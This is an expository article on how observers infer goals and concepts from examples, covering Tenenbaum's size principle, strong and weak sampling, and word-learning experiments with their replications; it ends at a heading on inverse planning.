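# Favouring narrow hypotheses when inferring human goals from observed behaviour

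## What does it mean to favour a narrow hypothesis about someone's goal?

Goal inference is working out what a person is trying to achieve by watching what they do. Psychologists model how people do this with one another, and engineers build systems that learn a user's preferences from recorded behaviour, often as a reward function, which scores states or actions by how good they are for the user. Most actions fit several goals, some specific and some general, so an observer has to decide how much weight to give each.

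Suppose a woman has gone to the same café three times. She may want only that café, any café, or any warm place to sit, such as the public library. Her visits so far fit all three goals, and the difference shows only when circumstances change. If the café is shut, a helper who thinks she wants a warm place will point her to the library, while a helper who thinks she wants that café will tell her when it reopens.

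Each of these accounts is a goal hypothesis, a possible answer to what she wants that specifies which outcomes would satisfy her. The size of a hypothesis is the number of outcomes it allows, and a narrow hypothesis allows few. "That café" allows one place, "any café" allows many, and "any warm place" allows more still. The prior of a hypothesis is its plausibility before anyone has watched her. Plenty of people like cafés in general and few are devoted to a single one, so an observer might start out leaning towards the broader account. The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable it makes the observed behaviour. Three visits to one café are what we would expect if she wanted that café, but a little odd if she wanted only warmth, since the town has many other heated rooms. The posterior of a hypothesis is its plausibility after the observer combines the prior and the likelihood. The narrow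 account may have the higher posterior even if it had the lower prior.

An observer may also act on the narrow account as a precaution, thinking that a wrong guess in that direction does less harm, even while believing that the broad account is more likely. Probability theory can support a belief about which account is more likely, but it can't justify the precaution by itself, because that also requires a premise about how much harm each mistake would do.

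In AI safety, the phrase "narrow value learning" has yet another meaning. Paul Christiano's essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on Arbital, uses it for learning a person's limited subgoals and instrumental values, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, rather than her preferences about the very long run. Such a subgoal can itself allow many outcomes or few, since "any time on Tuesday" allows far more than "Tuesday at ten".

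### The size principle

Bayes' rule states how prior and likelihood combine. For a hypothesis h and a set of observations X,

p(h | X) = p(X | h) × p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′)

where p(h) is the prior, p(X | h) the likelihood and p(h | X) the posterior. The sum at the bottom runs over every hypothesis under consideration and makes the posteriors add up to one. It is the same for all of them, so it drops out when an observer compares two: the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

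Nothing in the rule mentions size. Size comes in through an assumption about where the observations came from. Tenenbaum (1999), in *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, studied how people learn a concept from a few positive examples, and he supposed that each example is an independent random draw from the things that truly fall under the concept, with every such thing equally likely to turn up. He named this strong sampling. Write |h| for the size of h. If h is the true concept, the chance of drawing any particular member is 1/|h|. Independent draws multiply, so for n examples

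p(X | h) = (1/|h|)^n if every example falls under h, and 0 otherwise.

For two hypotheses that both fit the data, the likelihood ratio in favour of h₁ is therefore (|h₂|/|h₁|)^n. This is the size principle. Among hypotheses consistent with the examples, smaller ones gain weight exponentially with the number of examples, because each hypothesis divides a total probability of one among the things it allows, and a larger hypothesis leaves less for each.

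The standard illustration is the number game. In Tenenbaum's version, from *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, a short computer program accepts some numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest according to a simple concept. The learner sees a few randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts and must work out which others it accepts. Suppose the numbers are 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Powers of two" comes to mind at once, but "even numbers" and many other sets fit just as well.

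| Hypothesis | How many numbers it allows | Probability of drawing 16, 8, 2, 64 | Compared with "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 16, 8, 2 and 64 | 4 | 1 in 256 | 5 times higher |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 | 2 times higher |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | equal |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6.25 million | 4,800 times lower |
| All numbers from 1 to 100 | 100 | 1 in 100 million | 77,000 times lower |

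There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and fifty even numbers up to 100. After the single example 16, the likelihoods are 1/6 and 1/50, a ratio of about 8 to 1. After four examples the ratio is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. An observer who initially thought even numbers a hundred times more plausible would still favour powers of two by 48 to 1.

Tenenbaum describes the intuition behind this arithmetic as a wish to avoid suspicious coincidences. If the program accepted all even numbers, it would be strange for four random picks all to be powers of two. The same reasoning applies beyond numbers. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Austin, Dallas and Houston, which could be a sample of American cities but look much more like a sample of Texan ones. The coincidence builds up over several examples, and Austin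 alone would hardly make anyone think of Texas in particular. This is why a prior cannot replace the size principle. A learner who simply ranked "powers of two" above "even numbers" from the start would prefer it just as strongly before any examples, or after one, as after four, and Tenenbaum points out that nobody's intuition works like that.

The exact odds depend on some choices that are easy to overlook. Padmanabhan and colleagues count seven powers of two, because they include 1, and that alone lowers the odds from 4,800 to 1 to about 2,600 to 1. Tenenbaum notes that a teacher who shows four examples would probably show four different ones, and if draws cannot repeat, the ratio rises to about 15,000 to 1. The range of numbers matters far more. If it runs to 1,000 instead of 100, there are 500 even numbers but only nine powers of two, so the same four examples favour the narrow rule by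 more than nine million to one. The rules of a game fix the range, but someone observing the woman has no fixed list of places where she could have sat down. How much her visits seem to favour the narrow account will depend on whether the list covers her street or the whole city, and whether it counts the library as one place or as forty chairs. Such choices change the strength of the preference but not its direction, so long as the narrower hypothesis sits inside the broader one.

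### Small is not the same as simple

If likelihood were all that mattered, the top hypotheses in the table would be ones that hardly anyone would take seriously. The set of exactly the four numbers seen would come first, beating "powers of two" by 5 to 1. "Powers of two except 32" also beats the plain rule, by about 2 to 1, because it guarantees that 32 won't appear, while the plain rule leaves that to chance.

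Both hypotheses lose because of their low priors. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, a textbook treatment of the thesis, calls the version without 32 "conceptually unnatural" and gives it little initial weight. If the plain rule starts a hundred times more plausible, it is still 48 times more plausible after the four examples. More examples can overcome this difference. Tenenbaum imagines fifteen in a row, all powers of two and none of them 32, and asks whether the balance might then shift. After fifteen, the likelihood ratio favours the exception by about 15 to 1, but with starting odds of a hundred to one against it, the exception would need 26 such examples to become more probable than the plain rule. That seems reasonable, since someone who has watched a program print many powers of two but never 32 should begin to suspect that 32 is excluded.

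A low prior for an arbitrary small set can follow from counting rather than taste. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four numbers from a hundred. If a learner considers "some arbitrary set of four" exactly as plausible as "powers of two" and divides that plausibility evenly among the possible sets, each set's prior is about 3.9 million times lower than that of "powers of two". A fivefold gain in likelihood is far too small to make up the difference.

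The size principle does little for a learner with no prior preferences among hypotheses. The numbers from 1 to 100 have 2^100 subsets, or about 10^30. If each is equally plausible at the start, then after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, the learner gives every other number the same chance of belonging, a little under one half, so 32 is no more likely than 87. Each small set that fits the examples does gain probability relative to each larger one, but mid-sized sets are so much more numerous that they still hold most of the total. Tenenbaum concluded that a learner needs both prior beliefs about which concepts are natural and a model of how the examples arose.

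The size of a hypothesis is how much it allows, and its simplicity is how naturally or briefly someone can describe it. "Even numbers" is simple but large, while "powers of two except 32" is small but contrived. Murphy calls the size principle a form of Ockham's razor, which is fair as long as one remembers that the principle favours hypotheses that allow fewer possibilities, regardless of how long their descriptions are. Tenenbaum loosely describes the rule people settle on in the number game as the most specific one that covers the examples and is also psychologically simple.

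Tenenbaum's own prior for the game keeps the two considerations separate. He used 5,083 hypotheses: 33 mathematical ones, such as squares, primes and multiples of small numbers, and every interval of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100. He split the prior weight equally between the two groups. Because there are so many intervals, an average one starts out about 150 times less plausible than a mathematical rule, whatever its size. The likelihood is then higher for smaller hypotheses.

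Inferring goals also takes both a preference for narrow hypotheses and prior knowledge of which hypotheses are plausible. "That café, at the window table, on wet days" may fit the woman's three visits perfectly, and it is narrower than "that café". An observer would pass over it because people's wants do not usually come with such specific conditions, and this knowledge about people does not come from the visits. Such knowledge also depends on the setting. Murphy gives the example of the series 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If the numbers illustrate an arithmetic rule, 400 is more likely than 1183 to belong with them, but if they are healthy cholesterol levels on some scale, 1183 is the better candidate.

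### Averaging over hypotheses

An observer who favours a narrow hypothesis does not have to bet everything on it. The Bayesian procedure for a new case y is to add up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it:

p(y belongs | X) = Σ p(h | X), summed over every h that contains y.

If a learner considers only three hypotheses from the table (powers of two, even numbers and all numbers) and starts by treating them as equally likely, then after the single example 16, the chance that the program accepts 88 is about 15 percent. Two of the three hypotheses include 88, but the most likely one does not. The chance for 87 is about 5 percent. After all four examples, the chances fall to roughly 1 in 4,500 for 88 and 1 in 77,000 for 87. As evidence accumulates, the learner goes from hedging to making predictions that look as if it had adopted a rule.

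How quickly the evidence favours the smallest hypothesis depends on how much smaller it is than its nearest rival. Tenenbaum also used the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple arithmetic rule, so the best candidates are intervals. "Numbers from 16 to 23" has eight members and "numbers from 15 to 24" has ten, so four examples favour the smaller by only (10/8)^4, or about 2.4 to 1, though four can be decisive when the sizes differ more. Dozens of overlapping intervals remain plausible, and the probability that a new number belongs falls gradually on either side of the examples. Similarly, a few visits to the same café can separate a preference for that café from a preference for any café in the city, but it would take many more visits to separate "cafés within ten minutes' walk" from "cafés within twelve", because those two sets are close in size.

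The case of closely packed hypotheses has an exact solution. Tenenbaum's *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* considers a learner who must find the healthy range of two quantities, cholesterol and insulin, from the readings of a few healthy people. Healthy levels of each lie between a minimum and a maximum, so the healthy range is a rectangle on a chart with one quantity along each axis. The size of a hypothesis is the area of its rectangle, and each example multiplies the likelihood by one over that area.

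It is easiest to take one axis at a time. Suppose n readings span a range r. The smallest interval that contains them has length r, and one that reaches a distance d further has length r + d, so its likelihood is lower by the factor (r/(r + d))^n. Now add up the contributions of all the intervals that contain the readings, using a prior that prefers no particular location or scale (mathematically, a prior proportional to one over the length). The probability that a new reading at distance d beyond the outermost example is still healthy comes out as

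(r/(r + d))^(n − 1), for two or more examples.

For the full rectangle, the learner multiplies the two factors, one for each axis. If the learner draws the boundary where this probability falls to one half, the boundary lies r beyond the outermost reading with two examples, 0.41r with three, 0.15r with six, and just over 0.01r with fifty. More examples move the boundary inward, and more widely scattered examples move it outward along the axis on which they are scattered. Both effects follow from the likelihood, so no one has to add them separately. Experiments can test whether people draw their boundaries this way.

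Tenenbaum compares this learner with a much older rule he calls MIN, which always chooses the smallest hypothesis that covers the examples. The Bayesian learner favours a narrow hypothesis only to the extent that the examples support it. In the rectangle task, MIN draws the tightest box around the points, even when there are only two. The two learners agree when data are plentiful, but Tenenbaum calls MIN too conservative when data are scarce. In the number game, the smallest of the standard hypotheses that contains 16 is "powers of four", so after that one example MIN accepts only 4, 16 and 64. If 8 then appears, MIN has to widen its hypothesis to "powers of two". Murphy remarks that MIN's predictions therefore stay the same or grow broader as evidence comes in, whereas one would expect evidence to reduce a learner's uncertainty.

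### Where the examples came from

All of this depends on strong sampling, as Tenenbaum says explicitly. Suppose instead that the learner or a hundred-sided spinner picks the numbers, and the program only answers yes or no. If the spinner lands on the same four numbers, 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the program answers yes each time, the spinner's run is still remarkable, but it no longer counts against "even numbers", because a program that accepts even numbers would have given the same answers.

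Tenenbaum calls this weak sampling: the examples arise without regard to the concept, and only afterwards does it emerge that they fit. The algebra is short. The spinner has a 1 in 100 chance of landing on any number, whichever hypothesis is true. The probability of the four numbers with their four yeses is thus (1/100)^4 under every hypothesis that contains them all, and zero under every other. The common factor cancels, which is why authors usually write the weak-sampling likelihood as 1 for a consistent hypothesis and 0 for an inconsistent one. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, put the two cases side by side. For one observation that fits both hypotheses,

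- under strong sampling, posterior odds = (|h₂|/|h₁|) × prior odds;
- under weak sampling, posterior odds = prior odds.

A learner who assumes weak sampling no longer prefers the smaller hypothesis, and further examples of the same kind do not restore the preference. Murphy shows this in the number game with three consistent hypotheses (powers of two, even numbers, all numbers) and equal priors. The number 88 fits two of the three, so its probability is 2/3, while 87 fits only one, so its probability is 1/3. Those figures would be the same after four hundred powers of two as after four. In the rectangle task, a learner who assumes weak sampling and has a typical size in mind puts the boundary at a fixed distance beyond the examples, however many there are. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) isolate the effect of size in the number game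 by replacing the size-based likelihood with the yes-or-no one and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

Murphy criticises weak sampling because a learner that assumes it never converges on the truth. That criticism is sound when a teacher is giving the learner positive examples and the learner fails to take this into account. It doesn't apply when the examples come from a spinner, because a spinner also lands on numbers that the program rejects. If the program rejects 88, for example, the learner can rule out "even numbers". A learner can therefore still reach a narrow hypothesis under weak sampling, but only if it sees rejections.

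An observer cannot tell from the four numbers alone which story is true. The size principle therefore rests on a factual claim about how the data arose, and an observer who gets that claim wrong will be more confident than the evidence justifies. The claim could easily be false in the woman's case. Suppose a colleague chooses the meeting place each time and she merely agrees. She would have agreed if she wanted that café, any café, or any warm room, so her three visits are no evidence about which she wanted. Or suppose the observer is a computer system whose only data come from the café's loyalty card. The card would record visits to that café alone, whatever she wanted and wherever else she went. In both cases, more visits, however many, would give no reason to prefer the narrow hypothesis. A designer might still want the system to act on that hypothesis out of caution, but would have to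 defend the choice as a precaution.

Real observations often lie somewhere between the two assumptions. Navarro and colleagues imagine someone learning how strong beer is. The first two beers to come along are both Victoria Bitter, at 4.6 percent alcohol, the third is a Tooheys New at 4.6 and the fourth a Coopers Pale Ale at 4.5. As four independent draws from the world's beers, these would be good evidence that all beer has between 4 and 5 percent. But the second Victoria Bitter repeats the first, and all the brands are Australian and tend to turn up in the same bars, so it would be unwise to be astonished by a Belgian beer at 8.5. To capture this they give each observation a probability θ of being a strong sample and 1 − θ of being a weak one. The likelihood of a single consistent example becomes

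(1 − θ)/N + θ/|h|

where N is the number of all possible items. Setting θ to 1 gives back the size principle and setting it to 0 removes it. In between, the preference for small hypotheses is weaker but far from negligible. For the four powers of two, θ = 0.5 brings the ratio over "even numbers" down from 4,800 to about 1,200 to 1, and even θ = 0.1 leaves it at about 30 to 1.

Navarro and colleagues also suggest a rougher way to think of the discount, in which n observations count as only θn genuine ones. At θ = 0.5 the four examples would count as two, and the ratio would be about 69 to 1, well below 1,200. The mixture suits a learner who is unsure whether each example came from the concept at all, whereas the reduced count suits one who suspects that some examples are copies of others. Copying is usually the bigger concern with a person's habits. Someone who liked a café on Monday may go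 back on Tuesday and Wednesday without reconsidering, and the three visits then amount to little more than one decision.

The woman's case also differs from the number game because she does not pick at random, even when she chooses freely and afresh each time. If she wants any warm place and the café is next door to her office, she will go there every time. The likelihood of her three visits under the broad hypothesis is then close to one, however many warm places the town contains. The number of places that would satisfy her is a fair guide to the likelihood only if she is about equally likely to go to any of them. Otherwise the observer needs to know how inconvenient each alternative would have been for her, and must replace the uniform draw with a model of how people plan.

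## Do people generalise this way when they learn concepts?

Tenenbaum's ideal learner narrows its guess as it sees more similar examples, provided it assumes that the examples were drawn from within the concept. Psychologists have mostly tested whether people do the same by teaching them new words. Someone who hears a Dalmatian called a "fep" can't tell whether the word means Dalmatian, dog or animal, because all three fit. Psychologists call these the subordinate, basic and superordinate levels. People normally name things at the basic level, which here is "dog".

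### One Dalmatian or three

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 students to help a puppet who spoke another language pick out the objects he wanted. On each trial, the students saw one or three photographs labelled with a new word, then chose the other objects the word applied to from a display of 24. When the example was a Dalmatian, the display held two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, and sixteen vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used peppers and trucks in the same way.

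After one example, the students extended the word to 76 percent of the basic-level matches (for a Dalmatian, dogs of other breeds). After three examples of the same narrow kind, they extended it to only 16 percent. They chose about 95 percent of the other Dalmatians in both cases, so the extra examples had not just made them more reluctant to choose anything.

| Examples shown | Adults: other dogs chosen | Adults: other animals chosen | Children: other dogs chosen | Children: other animals chosen |
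|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

*Dogs stand here for all three sets of objects; the percentages are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles. The children's figures come from Xu and Tenenbaum's third experiment.*

The lower half of the table shows that more evidence does not always make people generalise more narrowly. Adults were more willing to include other dogs after three different dogs than after one, and three different animals raised the share of other animals they included from 9 percent to 87 percent. People moved towards the smallest natural category that held all the examples. If they had only been growing more cautious, they would not have broadened the word so readily.

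The children in the table were three and four years old. In an earlier experiment, Xu and Tenenbaum let 36 children of that age choose freely among real toys, and found a smaller drop in basic-level matches, from 31 percent after one example to 13 percent after three. But the children who saw three toys had also heard the word three times, so the drop could have come from repetition strengthening the link between the sound and what they saw. In the later experiment, with another 36 children, the experimenter therefore picked up the single toy three times and named it each time, while she named each of the three toys once. She also asked about ten toys one by one, because some children had been shy of choosing. Basic-level matches now fell from 40 percent with one toy to 6 percent with three. The children seemed to be keeping track of how many things had the name rather than how often they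 heard it.

Adults were much more likely than children to assume that a word for one Dalmatian covered all dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people learn this convention from long experience of how words work. Their model represents it as extra prior weight on basic-level categories, which it needed to fit the adults' answers but not the children's.

The model also needs a size for each category, and nobody can count all possible dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum had the students rate how alike pairs of the objects were, and then grouped the objects into a tree, joining the most similar first. Each cluster in the tree is a hypothesis about the word. Its height, the average dissimilarity of its members, stands in for its size, so that

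p(X | h) = [1 / (height of h + a small constant)]^n

for n examples that all fall in the cluster. The prior is proportional to the gap between a cluster's height and the height of the next cluster up, which favours groups that stand apart from their surroundings. "Size" here means variety, then, and a category with a million near-identical members would count as small. The ratings also came from the same students, after the word task, with instructions to attend to whatever had mattered in their choices. That makes the model's close fit to the adults less impressive than it would be if the ratings had come from strangers. The drop from 76 to 16 percent doesn't depend on the model at all.

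### The dispute over the effect

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) thought that memory and attention might explain the narrowing without any reasoning about probability. When people see three nearly identical peppers side by side, they compare them, notice small shared features such as a dark patch near the stem, and look for the same features in new peppers. When they see only one pepper, they have nothing to compare it with and remember it more vaguely. If so, showing the peppers one after another should weaken the effect.

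The researchers first repeated the original task with 19 adults, who chose 48 percent of the basic-level matches after one example and 11 percent after three. They then showed another 20 adults the three examples one at a time, for a second each. The effect reversed, with this group choosing 31 percent after one example and 53 percent after three. In a third experiment, 19 adults saw six examples one at a time at a single spot on the screen. Doubling the number of examples squares the preference that the size principle gives to the narrow meaning, so the narrowing should have been very strong. Instead, people chose 40 percent after one example and 52 percent after six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

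*Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) raised a different difficulty. In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, a learner who has seen one Labrador called "fep" gives the word a 71 percent chance of covering a terrier, and a learner who has seen three Labradors gives it a 12 percent chance. This drop requires both a narrow hypothesis (Labradors) and a basic-level one (dogs), so a child with no separate concept of Labradors wouldn't show it. The model therefore implies that the drop should get larger as children learn more categories. In simulations based on what individual children knew, Jenkins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between category knowledge and the size of the drop.

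The children showed the opposite. Parents of 41 children filled in a survey of which category names their child recognised, and Jenkins and colleagues divided the children at the median score. Among those who knew fewer categories, the share of basic-level choices fell from 26 percent after one example to zero after three. Among those who knew more, it didn't fall. A second experiment added ribbons to two of the three toys so that nobody could mistake them for one toy, and the two groups differed in the same way. The share dropped to 6 percent among children with less knowledge and went from 25 to 35 percent among those with more, though that rise could be due to chance.

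The groups were small, with about ten children each in the first experiment. The second experiment was only partly a fresh test, because its comparison group was the children from the first who had seen one example. Age did not explain the difference, since it was unrelated to the survey scores. An earlier report from the same project, *When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (2011), also found that repeatedly stressing the new words made the effect disappear in all the children. The current Bayesian model wrongly predicts how children with larger vocabularies generalise, but Jenkins and colleagues suggest that such a model might still work if it included what children know about how words are formed.

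The order of the trials explains at least part of the reversal that Spencer and colleagues found. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) noticed that the two laboratories had used different trial orders as well as different picture timing. The original adult experiment began with the one-example trials, while the experiments that showed a reversal began with the trials with three similar examples. Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments with 50 adults in each, varying the timing, the order, the grouping of the trials and whether the same word was repeated for the same kind of object. They registered their plans in advance for ten of the experiments.

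They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect. A positive figure in this table means people generalised more narrowly after three examples than after one.

| Which trials came first | How the examples appeared | Effect size (d) in each of three experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One example | Together | 1.27, 1.20, 1.10 |
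| One example | In turn | 1.43, 1.24, 1.27 |
| Three examples | Together | 0.02, −0.02, −0.04 |
| Three examples | In turn | −0.43, −0.30, −0.18 |

Lewis and Frank reproduced both laboratories' results when they copied the procedures exactly, but found that order accounted for nearly all the difference. The narrowing was large when the single example came first, whether people saw the three examples together or in turn, and disappeared when the three examples came first. Spencer and colleagues had tried putting the three examples first, with the pictures shown together, in two supplementary experiments, and concluded that order made no difference. But the narrowing was much smaller in those experiments (25 percent against 17 in one, 16 against 11 in the other) than in their first experiment (48 against 11), where the order of the two kinds of trial was random.

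Lewis and Frank suggest that people carry evidence over from one trial to the next. Someone who has already seen three green peppers treats the next green pepper as a fourth example, and so gives a narrow answer even though the experimenter counts the trial as having one example. This explanation keeps the Bayesian reasoning and drops the assumption that each trial starts afresh. But if people were counting examples of a word, a new word should have reset the count, and changing the word made no difference. Lewis and Frank reply that the participants, who were never tested on the words, may have ignored them. People may also have repeated the sort of answer they had given before. The mild reversal when examples were shown one after another remains unexplained, and Lewis and Frank call their suggestion about it highly speculative.

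Giving each person only one trial removes the problem of order. In *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, Goldberg, Emberson and Treves recruited 511 adults online and gave each a single word to learn, for a kind of dog, bird, fish or flower. The 411 people in the main experiment generalised more narrowly after three examples than after one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (Z = 5.25). The effect was about the same whether the pictures appeared together or one at a time.

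The other 100 people saw the same picture three times. They too generalised about as narrowly as those who had seen three different pictures. Read strictly, this fits poorly with the size principle, because a repeated example shouldn't count as a fresh draw. It also seems to conflict with the finding that children who heard one toy named three times did not narrow. However, the adults may have believed they were seeing three different animals that looked alike, since they had the same instructions as the people who did see three different animals. Whether people discount repeated evidence as they should is less settled than whether they narrow.

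Goldberg and colleagues found no sign of the reversal and say they can't explain it. Their result and Lewis and Frank's experiments make it hard to argue that adults narrow their generalisations only when they can compare examples side by side.

### What a theory of memory can add

In *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues later turned the memory account into a model that simulates nerve activity. Each object produces a peak of activity in a field that represents features and positions. When similar objects appear together, their peaks inhibit one another and become sharper, so they respond only to very similar new objects. When the objects appear one at a time, the peaks stay broad and the model applies the word to a wider range of objects.

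Jenkins and colleagues fitted this model and the Bayesian one to the first two of the 2011 experiments, then applied both to the third, which used six examples, without refitting them. The neural model did better on all three, even after a penalty for having 19 adjustable quantities compared with the Bayesian model's two. On the third, the Bayesian model did worse than a rule that gave every choice a 50 percent chance.

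The Bayesian model could not have reproduced this reversal, in which three Dalmatians support a broader meaning than one does. Under strong sampling, each further Dalmatian moves weight towards the narrow meaning. Jenkins and colleagues also let the model switch to a form of weak sampling, but under that setting further examples change nothing. If the reversal is a real feature of how people learn, the theory needs an addition, and memory is a sensible candidate.

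In the neural model, timing causes the reversal, but the model was fitted only to data from experiments that changed timing and order together. When Lewis and Frank showed examples one at a time but put the single example first, they found some of the largest narrowing effects in the literature. A model in which showing examples one at a time is enough to produce broad generalisation would have trouble explaining this result.

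Spencer and colleagues also concede that memory and comparison do not straightforwardly explain two results that the Bayesian account had predicted. People generalise differently depending on who chose the examples, even when the examples are the same, and infants take account of what else could have been chosen. In both cases the examples the learner sees can be identical, so comparing their features does not explain the difference.

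### Who picked the examples

In a second study, also from 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether it matters who chooses the examples. Learners saw three objects of the same narrow kind, all with the same new name. For some learners, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. For the rest, the teacher named one object, and the learner, who didn't know the word, picked the other two and found out that they had the same name. The teacher's examples are a strong sample and the learner's guesses are closer to a weak one, so learners should favour the narrow meaning more when the teacher chooses.

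They did, and the effect was large, with a d of 1.49 for 14 adults and 1.21 for 24 children. These figures were very uncertain because the samples were so small, and the 95 percent interval for the adults ran from 0.01 to 2.97. Lewis and Frank repeated the study five times with adults in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016).

| Replication | People recruited | Effect size (d) | 95% interval |
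|---|---|---|---|
| 1, online | 294 | 0.17 | −0.17 to 0.51 |
| 2, online, with a picture of the teacher | 150 | 0.33 | −0.22 to 0.88 |
| 3, in person | 41 | 0.45 | −0.38 to 1.28 |
| 4, online, with more uniform objects | 200 | 0.59 | 0.15 to 1.03 |
| 5, same as 4, sample size fixed in advance | 500 | 0.71 | 0.43 to 0.99 |

All five effects went in the predicted direction, though only the last two were clearly different from zero. Pooling all five with the two original results gives a d of 0.53 (interval 0.28 to 0.78), about a third of the original adult figure of 1.49. If both groups' tendencies follow a bell curve, a d of 0.53 means that the average person who chose the examples would generalise more broadly than about 70 percent of the people whose teacher chose them. With a d of 1.49, that would be 93 percent.

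Lewis and Frank warn against concluding from the table that better materials gradually brought the effect out, although the theory does predict a weaker effect when the narrow kinds are hard to tell apart. The fourth and fifth replications used the same procedure and still differed by 0.12, while the second differed from the first by only 0.16. Lewis and Frank also had to exclude many participants, including almost a third of those in the largest replication, often because their answers fitted neither the narrow meaning nor the broad one. On this evidence, the source of the examples matters to people, but much less than the number of examples does. Many adults who had chosen the examples without knowing the meaning still settled on the narrow one, whereas a learner following the theory exactly would not have narrowed the meaning any further after the first example.

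Infants generalise in a similar way when they learn about a property rather than a word. In *Infants Consider Both the Sample and the Sampling Process in Inductive Generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested infants of about 15 months. An experimenter took three blue balls from a box of blue and yellow ones, squeezed them to make them squeak, and then handed the infant a yellow ball. When most of the balls in the box were blue, drawing three blue ones was unremarkable, and infants tended to try squeezing the yellow one. When most were yellow, drawing three blue ones was a suspicious coincidence, and fewer infants tried, as though they thought the experimenter had been picking out squeaky balls and only the blue ones squeaked.

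Gweon and colleagues then gave some infants cues that the balls had come out of the box regardless of whether they squeaked. Under this weak sampling, an unlikely run of blue balls carries no information about the yellow ones, and the infants' behaviour changed accordingly. With no cues either way, infants acted as if strong sampling held. That default works well for a child surrounded by helpful adults, but it would mislead an observer who relied on data like the café's loyalty card.

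### People differ, and so do tasks

Navarro and colleagues used their mixed model, which gives each example a probability θ of being a strong sample, to estimate what individuals assume about how examples are chosen. In simple tasks, people saw examples along a single dimension and judged how far a property extended beyond them. Most people's answers fitted some mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the proportions varied greatly from person to person, which group averages can hide. The mixture also depended on how the information people saw was structured.

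Such differences in θ could exist and yet hardly show in the experiments with dogs. Suppose that Dalmatians make up a tenth of all dogs, and dogs a tenth of all the things that might have been labelled. Ignoring priors, the mixture formula gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the narrow meaning after three Dalmatians if θ is 1. The odds are still about 770 to 1 at θ = 0.5 and 190 to 1 at θ = 0.1, but fall to 6 to 1 at θ = 0.01. Someone who only faintly suspected that the examples came from inside the concept would therefore answer much like someone who was certain of it. The same differences in θ do show up in people's answers when the rival hypotheses are close in size, as with overlapping intervals on a scale.

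The principle also describes people's judgements less well outside word learning. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested it in judgements about which kinds of thing share a property, and found that people followed it inconsistently. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Size, Number of Categories and Sampling Assumptions*, identified one circumstance that matters, which is whether the learner is deciding how far a single concept extends or which of several groups a new item belongs to. Standard theories of the first task, generalisation, predict that more examples tighten the concept, whereas standard theories of the second, categorisation, predict that more examples of a group make a new item more likely to be assigned to it.

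Hendrickson and colleagues used tasks that looked the same and changed only whether people had to generalise from one category or choose between two. Extra examples affected people's responses differently in the two tasks, and when people were generalising, the effect also depended on how they thought the examples had arisen. Neither family of theories explained both results without changes. An experimenter who asks "is this a fep?" may therefore see tightening that would not appear with the question "is this a fep or a dax?"

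### Examples met on separate occasions

The case for narrowing is weakest when examples are spread out over time. In nearly all the experiments described so far, the examples arrived within seconds of each other. Outside the laboratory, a child may hear a word on Monday and again on Thursday, just as an observer sees a person's choices over weeks.

In *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell had adults learn words from examples in separate situations. Each word always referred to the same narrow kind, such as Dalmatians. People mostly settled on the basic-level meaning, "dog", and showed little sign of noticing the coincidence. Raising the number of examples from three to five didn't change this.

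Children did much the same. In *Spotting Dalmatians*, Wang and Truswell (2019) found that children preferred the basic-level meaning, "dog", even when the word had only ever referred to Dalmatians. They interpret this as learners remembering a guess about the word's meaning from one occasion to the next, rather than the examples themselves. A child who decides on Monday that "fep" means dog will find that the guess still fits when another Dalmatian is called a fep on Thursday, and has no reason to revise it. But the size principle requires the learner to remember that all the feps so far were Dalmatians, and the guess "dog" doesn't include that information.

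This is a limit on memory more than on reasoning, and it need not apply to a machine that keeps complete records. But it makes human learning a weaker precedent for narrowing hypotheses over long stretches of scattered evidence than the three Dalmatians suggest. Choe and Papafragou (2025) describe learners as eventually having to set aside their preference for basic-level meanings to acquire words at other levels. Something other than repetition may usually lead them to do this. In Wang and Truswell's second experiment, some of the children learned the narrow meaning across separate occasions after hearing "It's a kind of dog."

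## Do models of rational planning already favour narrow goals?

Inverse planning replaces the random draw behind the size principle with a model of choice. The observer asks which goal would lead a roughly rational planner to act as the person did. These models favour narrow goals without an added rule, but how strongly they do so depends on how much time or effort the person's alternatives would have taken.

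### Running a planner backwards

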